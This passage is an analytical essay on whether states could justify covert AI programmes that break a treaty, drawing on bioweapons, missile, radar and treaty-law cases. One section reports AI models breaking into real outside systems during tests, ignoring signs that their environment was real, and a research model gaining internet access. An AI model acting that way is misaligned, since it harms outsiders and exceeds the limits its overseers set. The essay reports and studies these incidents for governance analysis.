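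American agencies had encouraged this suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969, they used a double agent to pass on the claim that a secret American programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the operation had stopped by the middle of that year.

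The two historians have not always described the deception's effect in the same way. Their 2012 book suggests that it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief and given the programme impetus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The book also found that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing so (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. These judgments are compatible, since a false belief can increase production of one weapon without being the reason for the whole programme. Leitenberg points out that there is no mention of the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. That is weak evidence about a decision made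 fifteen years earlier, and the interviews with former officials and scientists are stronger evidence.

Fear of American cheating probably helped win support for the programme, but it does not explain why the programme existed. The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had such a programme. Zilinskas attributes the later expansion to six factors, including the institutions left from that earlier work, the armed forces' desire for any new Western technology, and the high chance of keeping the programme secret. Ambitious scientists also wanted money for genetic engineering. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, reportedly said that the party would not fund ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas is not certain the quotation is authentic, but most of the former weapons scientists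 interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the programme's most influential advocate.

Zilinskas argues that the most senior intelligence officials would have seen raw reports showing that the American programme had ended, while military intelligence routinely exaggerated American capabilities to secure funding. Soviet agencies never found an American site where the supposed work was going on. The weapons were also poorly suited to the stated threat. Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States except Alaska, and many of the scientists thought the target was China.

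### The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Violations were hard to recognise because the treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and developers could test those from a fixed launcher on land. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* summarises the American evidence. Russia flew the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test alone could have been lawful, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile of forbidden range. American intelligence noticed the tests in 2008. The United States raised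 the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014.

Russia's foreign ministry replied that the United States had provided "absolutely no proof", the Arms Control Association reported. For more than three years, Russia did not acknowledge that the 9M729 missile existed. After Washington published the missile's designation in late 2017, Russia acknowledged it but said the treaty permitted it, because it was an upgraded short-range missile that had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés. The United States and its NATO allies stayed away, and American officials objected that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile flew.

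Russia also countered that the United States had violated the treaty by using intermediate-range rockets as targets in missile-defence tests, flying armed drones that met the definition of a cruise missile, and installing Mk-41 launchers in Romania for missile defence. The United States answered that the targets had never carried weapons and so fell outside the treaty's definition, and that drones return to base like aircraft. Mk-41 launchers on ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, but the United States said the Romanian version lacked the necessary software and equipment.

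Russia's complaint about the launchers was its most substantial. It failed legally because, as the Federation of American Scientists explained, a launcher was forbidden only if it had fired a banned missile from the ground. But in August 2019, the month the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile from an Mk-41 on land. Putin called the earlier US violation "evident and impossible to dispute", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test*. The test showed that Russia's worry was not far-fetched, but it did not prove a breach, because the test launcher was configured differently from the one in Romania. Even if Russia had been right about the launchers, its own missile would still have violated the treaty.

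Russia had other reasons to want the missile. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told the US defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China, which were not parties to it. That year Russia proposed, with American support, opening the treaty to all countries with such missiles, but no other country joined. Russia could have withdrawn by giving six months' notice, but it never did. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have stayed in to delay an American response while it finished developing the missile.

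In December 2017 the United States openly began research on its own intermediate-range missile as a hedge. It limited the research to what the treaty allowed and said it would stop if Russia returned to compliance. Talks failed in January 2019 when Russia offered to exhibit its missile but the United States insisted that Russia destroy it. The United States, which had already declared Russia in material breach, gave notice of withdrawal in February, also citing China's freedom to build such missiles. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

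Putin then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO governments rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729 (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). On 4 August 2025 Russia ended the moratorium. Its foreign ministry cited American launchers sent to Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, which it called "a direct, strategic threat to the security of our country" (TASS, *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*). The announcement broke no treaty, since none was in force. The launchers were not a reason for the original programme, which had probably begun by the mid-2000s, long before any of them arrived.

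Ukraine's foreign minister said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since late August and twice in 2022, according to The Moscow Times (2025). A senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media. Ukraine is not a neutral source, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019. But if that distance is right, it is very hard to reconcile with a maximum range of less than 480 kilometres.

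### The same arguments for advanced AI

The AI programmes described here break no treaty, and their supporters promote them in public. The supporters' arguments are relevant because a government could use them if it later accepted a limit and broke it.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. According to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), the US Energy Department repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in 2025. In November 2025 President Trump made the same comparison in the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up science with AI.

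Berg and Ho estimate that a national project spending as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme did, about $244 billion a year, could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 200,000 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The run would use about 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, so nobody could hide a project that large. They do not predict that the United States will attempt such a project.

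More recent statements also present AI as a contest between states. In September 2026 Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States would stay ahead of China (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A month earlier Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had stressed the importance of measures to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. China's 2019 defence white paper predicted a shift towards "intelligent" warfare, but after the Shenzhen talks in November 2026 Beijing emphasised human control. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear set on a race to superintelligence. An American official who wanted to justify a secret breach by pointing to a Chinese one would need better evidence than talk of a race.

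Such evidence would be as hard to refute as to find. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Each side can therefore sincerely overestimate the other. The large stock of smuggled and untraced chips would make an accusation against China plausible without proving it. China could cite the commission's recommendation as a sign of American intentions. Either government could use the same material to make a counter-accusation, although neither the smuggling nor the recommendation breaks a treaty.

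A government could easily claim that a forbidden programme was permitted defensive work, because a model that finds flaws in the country's own software can also find them in an enemy's. A treaty that banned offensive AI would leave room for this claim, but a cap on training computation would apply whatever the model was for.

The threat-study argument is stronger for AI than for germs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in 2023 that some serious safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need access to such systems to solve those problems. A government could make the same argument for a secret model built to test its defences. But once the model exists, the government has the forbidden capability and could immediately use it for other purposes.

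A government that wanted a hedge could keep a reserve of chips, electricity and trained staff, the AI counterpart of the Soviet standby plants. A treaty could allow a declared reserve under inspection, as the INF Treaty allowed the American missile research. If the government hid the reserve, it would have a head start that the other parties had not agreed to.

### The fear of permanent defeat

The security motive is strongest if a short lead in AI could permanently settle the balance of power. Russia's missile posed no such threat. The US defence secretary, James Mattis, said in 2017 that it gave Russia no significant military advantage, and Washington had time for years of diplomacy. A state that discovered a rival's secret superintelligence six years late might have no effective response left. It would be too late for sanctions or withdrawal from the treaty, and the state's own compliance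 would have caused its defeat.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write that this argument assumes superintelligence would bring a very rapid leap in military power, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, and would defeat nuclear deterrence. Under those assumptions, a rational government might build it despite the danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, building looks safer.

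The calculation depends on the 20% chance of a Chinese breakthrough. If a treaty with good verification cut that chance to 5%, restraint would be safer. A secret American programme would raise the chance again if China found out.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the assumptions behind a race are true, the race is also dangerous for the state that wins. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project first. A system able to overpower any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even a controlled system would give whoever ran it enough power to overthrow their own government.

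They call the resulting choice a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and otherwise prefers to build. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then has an expected value of 10*p*, and building has an expected value of 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, so a state would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back.

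That low threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, which are invented. Holding back alone scores only one point less than a race, even though the security argument rests on the fear that it would lead to permanent defeat. If holding back alone scores −20 instead of 0, the required confidence rises to about 72%. If building alone scores 12 instead of 2, a state does better by building whatever its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Verification could still deter a breach in that case, but only if it detected the breach early enough for the other side to respond.

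A state could also choose a course between full restraint and an all-out race. It might exceed a cap slightly, expecting an advantage without much extra danger. Two governments that both feared superintelligence could each be tempted to do this.

Rendall and colleagues agree that a race would be dangerous but are less sure that it would lead to a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks might not stop a project. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless work. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. If Fearon is right, war is less likely, but a secret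 programme is also harder to justify as a defence against permanent defeat.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a superintelligence project could stay secret, unless better algorithms or distributed training removed the need for huge data centres. Secrecy would reduce the risk of a preventive attack, since the rival would not know there was anything to attack, but it would not reduce the risk of losing control of the AI. It would also keep out the inspectors and independent researchers who might notice that risk in time.

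## Testing whether a programme is defensive

A government can sincerely believe that its programme is defensive and still endanger other countries with it. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. The British often overlooked that their own navy could already cut Germany off from its trade and colonies.

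An adviser judging a defensive claim needs to know more than whether the government means well. According to Jervis, how much one state's protection threatens another depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

### Jervis's four cases

Attackers have the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis separates the cost of arms from the benefit of striking first. If a dollar spent on defence offsets more than a dollar spent on offence, states can probably avoid an arms race, because each needs only a small increase in arms to answer its rival's. If striking first brings no benefit, a crisis is less likely to turn into a war. Nobody can block a large nuclear attack, but the victim can destroy the attacker in return, so Jervis treats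 nuclear weapons as equivalent to an advantage for defenders.

Some preparations are clearly defensive, such as forts and fixed guns, which cannot occupy a neighbour's land. Whether others are defensive depends on the circumstances. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Where outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, peaceful states can recognise one another and will get some warning if a neighbour prepares to attack. They can also agree to ban the weapons that attackers need.

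| | Attackers have the advantage | Defenders have the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell offence from defence | Case 1: doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis rewards whoever strikes first | Case 2: the dilemma remains, but rivals can often be secure at the same time |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | Case 3: no dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states get a warning | Case 4: doubly stable. A state that is content with its position has no need for offensive weapons |

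Jervis thinks that case 2 fits most periods of history and that Europe before 1914 came close to case 1, largely because of what leaders believed. Trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage, so the technology of the time belonged in case 4, but governments expected whoever moved first to win quickly. Mistaken beliefs about AI could have the same effect.

### Where advanced AI fits

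Advanced AI belongs in the top row for now because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. A general-purpose model that can help plan a defence can also help plan an attack, and its data centre looks the same from above in both cases. Jervis expects peaceful states to get a warning only where offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to disguise, but the operator of a trained model could switch it from planning a defence to planning an attack in minutes.

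Software that proves a program free of a certain kind of error is mainly defensive, because it protects the program's users and is of little help to an attacker. How a state uses a general-purpose model can also show whether its work is defensive. One office might scan its own ministry's code and send out repairs, while another works through a list of foreign targets. But only someone with access to the office can see this, so a state that keeps its programme secret also hides the best evidence that the work is defensive.

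It is much less clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to deal with all of them. If a short lead in AI could produce a superintelligence able to disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, attackers would have a greater advantage than in any of Jervis's examples. But defenders can examine their own systems before an attacker does and can repair a flaw for every user at once. James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents, which would also favour defenders.

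With the AI of late 2026, case 2 seems to fit a rivalry between nuclear-armed states better, because nothing so far suggests that a lead of a few months would let either side escape retaliation. States without a nuclear deterrent are closer to case 1. Every state would be in case 1 if superintelligence brought the sudden leap in military power assumed in the argument for a race.

The better a state can survive being cheated, the longer it can wait for clear evidence before it responds. Jervis recalls the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, but supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". A government that defends a secret AI programme has to make the supporters' argument and should be able to explain why its country would have had no time to recover.

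### Rules about purpose and rules about capability

A treaty can forbid work because of its purpose or because of the capability it creates. Rules about purpose allow defensive work, and negotiators need not rewrite them whenever technology changes, but an inspector has to prove intent. Rules about capability require only a measurement, such as a missile's range or the FLOP in a training run. But they forbid some harmless work, and a limit on FLOP becomes less effective as algorithms improve.

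The first paragraph of Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological agents and toxins in "types and in quantities" that a party cannot justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a stock is legal depends on its purpose, but inspectors can measure its quantity as evidence of that purpose, since a laboratory that tests vaccines has no use for tons of anthrax. The second paragraph bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, and it makes no exception for protective work.

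Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, argues that "designed" refers to the object and not to its owner's plans. A rifle is designed to fire bullets, even if someone intends to stir paint with it. The United States has read the second paragraph more narrowly. According to the ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention*, the American view is that the ban covers items whose design shows either that they could have no use other than the forbidden one or that their makers meant them to be capable of it. The ICRC comments that few items would meet these criteria.

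### Three secret American projects

In September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret projects that tested the limits of this wording. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) quoted officials who defended the work and others who thought it might be illegal.

Project Clear Vision began in 1997, when the CIA feared that someone was selling a small Soviet-designed germ bomb. Its spies failed to obtain one, so the agency built a replica without a fuse and tested how well it spread harmless substitutes for germs. In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. It produced about a kilogram of harmless bacteria. Project Jefferson involved a plan to recreate an anthrax strain that had defeated Russia's vaccine in hamsters,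 and to test the American vaccine against it. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but had not received one. A Pentagon spokeswoman said in September 2001 that the department had not yet produced the strain (Brugger 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*), although Enemark writes as if it already existed.

Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that Clear Vision was lawful because its purpose was defensive. A State Department official replied that the ban on weapons covered even a partial model of a bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" of the convention. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, pointed out that the exception for protective work does not extend to delivery devices.

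The strict reading follows the text more closely. If the government's reading were right, a party could build every component of a germ weapon and call each one protective. The missing fuse is a better defence of Clear Vision than the programme's purpose, because a device that could not work as a bomb is arguably not a weapon. Enemark cites James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, for the view that the negotiators never meant to permit delivery devices for defence. But Leonard told the New York Times in 2001 that the research, as described to him, was "foolish, but not illegal".

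Enemark considers Clear Vision the most likely breach and the legality of Bacchus questionable at best. Jefferson is the closest to permissible, because a gram or less of a strain already described in a scientific journal could plausibly be used to test a vaccine. A new pathogen that nobody is known to possess would be much harder to justify as protection.

None of this suggests that the United States planned to attack anyone with germs, but the secrecy made the projects look worse. The United States had left all three out of the annual declarations that parties to the convention exchange. Some officials acknowledged to Miller and colleagues that the US government would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same work. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for others to present their own programmes as biodefence. American officials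 had a reason to fear openness, since inspections might show adversaries where the country was vulnerable, but any government with a covert programme can give that reason, whether or not it is true.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. A large radar that warns of an attack can also help direct interceptors, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outward. It set no such limits on radars for tracking objects in space. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Soviet Union said it was for space tracking.

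The radar's position and direction made this hard to believe. It stood more than 465 miles (750 kilometres) from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1987), Reagan told Congress that the radar closed the last gap in the Soviet missile-detection network and that its main function was not space tracking. According to Gertz's *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, an earlier classified report had found the radar incapable of tracking space launches.

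This evidence discredited the Soviet explanation, but it did not prove the Pentagon's argument that such radars could be the foundation of a nationwide missile defence, the outcome some American officials feared most. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that intelligence analysts disagreed with the Pentagon, partly because an enemy could easily destroy a few large, fixed installations. According to *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, other officials suggested that the radar was built inland because frozen tundra nearer the coast would have made maintenance extremely difficult. Podvig's *Russian Early-Warning System* supports the less alarming view, reporting that the Soviet government approved the radar in 1979 as part of its early-warning network, to cover the north-east.

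The radar was therefore probably defensive, in that its main job was to warn of an attack, but it still broke the treaty. The Soviet Union could have been honest about this purpose and proposed an exception on the grounds that the permitted location was impractical. Its false explanation gave American officials more reason to suspect the worst.

Some Soviet officials knew that the explanation was wrong long before their government admitted it. In a December 1986 note held by the National Security Archive, the official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. In November 1987 six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, signed a memo proposing to mothball the radar if the United States did the same with its radars in Greenland and Britain, as the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating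 to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* shows. They did not concede in the memo that the radar contradicted the treaty. In July 1988 the Soviet foreign ministry's chief arms control expert still maintained that the radar was for tracking "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

Shevardnadze finally told the Soviet parliament in October 1989 that the radar "directly and openly violated" the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. That may be true, but Katayev had written down the essential part almost three years earlier.

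### A checklist for AI

These cases suggest five things to examine when a state calls a forbidden AI programme defensive.

| What to examine | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Scale against the stated need | Whether the programme uses far more computing power than the stated task requires | That a small programme is harmless |
| Abilities the developers trained for | Whether they taught the system skills that defenders rarely need | Which abilities the system picked up without specific training |
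| Deployment and command | Who assigns the system's tasks, which networks it can reach and who receives the results | What the next government will do with it |
| A declared or narrower alternative | Whether the state could have met its need without a breach | Why the state chose secrecy |
| Acceptance of inspection | Whether the state will let others check its account | What is happening at places the inspectors do not visit |

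Scale is most useful as a test when someone can calculate how much the stated purpose requires. The Soviet Union's standby plants were far too large for protective work, while the amounts in the American projects fitted their stated purposes. This calculation is harder for a goal such as "keeping up with a rival's AI", because the state can always argue that it needs more.

Jervis offers a useful rule for judging a programme's abilities: weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, which is why many countries ban concealed weapons. Training an AI system to stay hidden in other people's networks would fit that description, but training it to recognise attacks would not. Secrecy about a whole programme is weaker evidence of offensive intent than secrecy built into a weapon, because a state may hide defensive work so that attackers cannot prepare for it.

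The most revealing question is often whether an alternative existed, because the answer does not depend on anyone's motives. Enemark cites a proposal by the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker that governments describe their defensive programmes in general terms, without technical details. The CIA could have declared Clear Vision this way, although that would not have settled whether the replica was legal. If a treaty would have allowed an AI programme once it was declared, keeping the programme secret is hard to defend.

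Inspection is informative only if inspectors have wide enough access. The Soviet Union let American visitors tour the Krasnoyarsk site in 1987, which the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* described as remarkable for a secret military installation. The radar was still illegal, and Soviet officials kept repeating the false explanation for at least ten months afterwards.

A government's statement that its programme is defensive is very weak evidence, because a government with an offensive programme can easily make the same claim. Both the Soviet Union and Iraq called their germ-weapons programmes defensive, as Miller and colleagues note. Suppose a treaty body thinks an exposed programme is equally likely to be defensive or offensive. Every government with a defensive programme would say it was defensive, and perhaps 95% of those with an offensive one would say the same. The statement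 should then raise the probability that the programme is defensive from 50% to only 51%.

Now suppose that 70% of governments with a defensive programme would open every relevant site and record to inspectors, but only 10% of governments with an offensive one would. Consent would then raise the probability that a programme is defensive from 50% to about 88%, and refusal would lower it to 25%. These figures are invented, but they show why an offer of access deserves far more weight than a promise. Granting access is riskier for a lying government, which would be exposed, than for an honest one, which would risk only its legitimate secrets.

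### An AI system that finds software flaws

The checklist is hardest to apply to an AI system that looks for flaws in software, because the same discovery can be used for a repair or an attack. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google.

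Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the repairs. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK (2026) had found no reports of mass attacks. Defenders seem to have done well, though they had help from researchers who reported the flaws instead of using them.

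Suppose a state has secretly trained a model above a treaty's compute limit and then claims that the model only searches the country's own software for flaws. The amount of computing power used would be weak evidence of whether the programme is defensive. Countries run much of the same software, so a flaw in PHP that the model found on a government server would also exist on foreign ones. Training the model to write working attacks would not prove that the programme is offensive, because defenders also write them to confirm that a flaw is real.

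Inspectors should learn more from how the state handles the flaws its model finds. A defensive office would report them to the software's maintainers and could show dated records of its reports. An office that kept them secret would leave its own country's computers vulnerable too, so it would need a good explanation. Inspectors could sample the model's findings and check how many had reached the maintainers and how quickly, although a dishonest state might keep a second, hidden list. The state would have a fair reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but not of those already fixed.

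The PHP audits also weaken the claim that this work requires a forbidden model, since the researchers used existing models, which the MIRI draft would leave in use. A more capable model might find flaws that current ones miss. That would be a reason to request permission to train one under supervision, but it would not explain why the state hid the programme.

### If the danger is loss of control

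The checklist assumes that the state can control its system. Some people who fear superintelligence argue that if the state cannot, its intentions do not matter, because an escaped AI system is equally dangerous whether it came from a defensive or an offensive laboratory. This is a strong argument for rules about capability, such as the MIRI draft's cap.

Events in 2026 support part of the argument. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the UK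 AI Security Institute replayed the scenario from a separate incident and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

In these cases, the testers' good intentions did not protect outsiders. But the models were carrying out assigned tasks, and what happened fell far short of a catastrophe, so these incidents are only limited evidence about a system nobody could stop.

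Purpose can still affect the danger. A system that repairs a ministry's code can work without an internet connection, while one that attacks foreign networks needs a way to reach them. But a system that defends a whole country's networks might need privileged access to all of them, which would make a failure worse. If a careful defensive programme had a 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe and a reckless offensive one had a 10% chance, the defensive programme would be much safer, but it would still expose other countries to a risk they had not agreed to.

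A treaty body should not excuse a dangerous programme because its purpose is defensive, but it should still try to find out the purpose. Jervis points out that a heavily armed state may be insecure rather than aggressive. Such a state may reduce its arms if others reassure it and add to them if others confront it.

The main objection to this emphasis on danger is that defensive technology can keep pace. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has argued since 2023 for speeding up technologies that favour defence. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe used a simple model of cyberattacks to show that growing investment by both sides can help attackers at first but favour defenders once investment is high enough.

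A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find any one of them with probability *p*, independently. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which on average number 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*). That is 9 flaws if *p* is 10%, 25 if it is 50%, 9 again if it is 90%, and only 1 if it is 99%. So as tools improve equally on both sides, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises until *p* reaches 50%, then falls.

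The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good tools and that defenders repair flaws immediately. A covert programme could make the first assumption false. If the attacker finds 90% of the flaws and the defender only 50%, the attacker has 45 out of every 100 flaws to use. The second assumption is also doubtful. Organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

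Better software security would also make it harder for an AI system to escape its owner's control, and developers are improving their own safeguards. After a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures would work only while people could recognise that something was wrong. If a system became too capable for people to supervise, other AI systems would have to watch it, and those systems might have the same faults.

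## Testing the legal grounds for breaking a treaty

The radar near Krasnoyarsk was probably defensive but still illegal, so a government cannot answer a charge of breach just by proving that its motives were peaceful. It can argue under the law of treaties that the treaty no longer binds it, because another party committed a material breach or because circumstances have changed fundamentally. It can also accept that the treaty binds it but plead self-defence, a countermeasure or necessity as an excuse under the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state breaks any international obligation. Some treaties also contain a security exception, and conduct within it is not a breach.

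If a treaty has validly ended, the state owes nothing further under it. An excuse for not complying lasts only as long as the situation that justified it. The state must then comply again, and it may have to pay for the damage its non-compliance caused.

The Vienna Convention sets the rules for ending treaties. The legal excuses for breaking one are in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

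A government may also deny that the programme was its own. Under the articles, a state is responsible for the actions of its ministries and armed forces, even when officials exceed their orders, and for those of a private company acting on its instructions or under its control. The law is less settled on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that the articles should be read to make a state responsible for the actions of the agents it deploys. Otherwise, a government could blame a forbidden training run on an agent that had exceeded its instructions.

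### The Danube dams

The leading decision on four of these grounds is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute about dams. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build two linked sets of locks and hydroelectric plants on the Danube. The larger plant, at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia, would produce up to 720 megawatts, and the smaller one, at Nagymaros in Hungary, 158. The two countries would share the costs and the electricity equally. Gabčíkovo would run mainly at times of peak demand, and the Nagymaros dam would even out the resulting surges of water.

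Many Hungarians came to fear that the project would harm the environment. In February 1989 Hungary agreed to speed it up, but in May it suspended work at Nagymaros and in October it abandoned the site. By then the Gabčíkovo dam was about 85% complete. Czechoslovakia responded with a plan, Variant C, to dam the Danube on its own territory and run Gabčíkovo alone. Construction began in November 1991. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later. In October Czechoslovakia closed the river and diverted 80 to 90% of its water.

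Hungary tried to sue that month, but the court had no jurisdiction without the other side's consent. In 1993, Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's part in the project, agreed to submit the dispute to it. The court rejected all of Hungary's grounds for stopping work and ending the treaty, but it also found the diversion illegal. It held that the treaty was still in force and suggested that both countries drop their financial claims, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Cultural happenings around Slovakia*.

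The illegal acts still influenced the outcome. The court held that an illegal act cannot create a legal right, but it also accepted that Gabčíkovo had been running for nearly five years and that building Nagymaros no longer served any purpose. A state with a finished covert AI system might similarly lose the legal argument but negotiate from a stronger position afterwards.

### Self-defence

Article 21 excuses a breach that is a "lawful measure of self-defence" under the UN Charter. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The response must be necessary and proportionate. Many lawyers think a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen, while others follow the literal text.

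The leading case on self-defence is Nicaragua v. United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had mined Nicaraguan ports, attacked oil installations and supported rebels against the government. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, where it said Nicaragua was arming rebels. The court held that supplying weapons to rebels is not in itself an armed attack. It is therefore very hard to see how a rival could commit one merely by training a powerful AI model in its own country.

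A government might quote another passage from the same judgment, in which the court said that no rule limits a state's armaments unless the state has accepted it. That helps a state that hasn't joined an AI treaty, but a party to the treaty has accepted its limits.

The plea of self-defence would be stronger after a real attack. If a rival used AI to disable a country's power grid, with effects as severe as those of bombing, the victim might argue that it needed a forbidden model to stop the attacks. Even then, Article 21 mainly excuses a breach towards the attacker and leaves open what the victim owes the treaty's other parties. It also does not excuse breaking a rule that states intended to follow even in war, such as the 1976 ban on hostile environmental modification. A ban on superintelligence would probably be such a rule if it were based on the danger of losing control, because that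 danger continues in wartime. Negotiators could remove the doubt by stating in the treaty that the ban applies during war.

### Countermeasures

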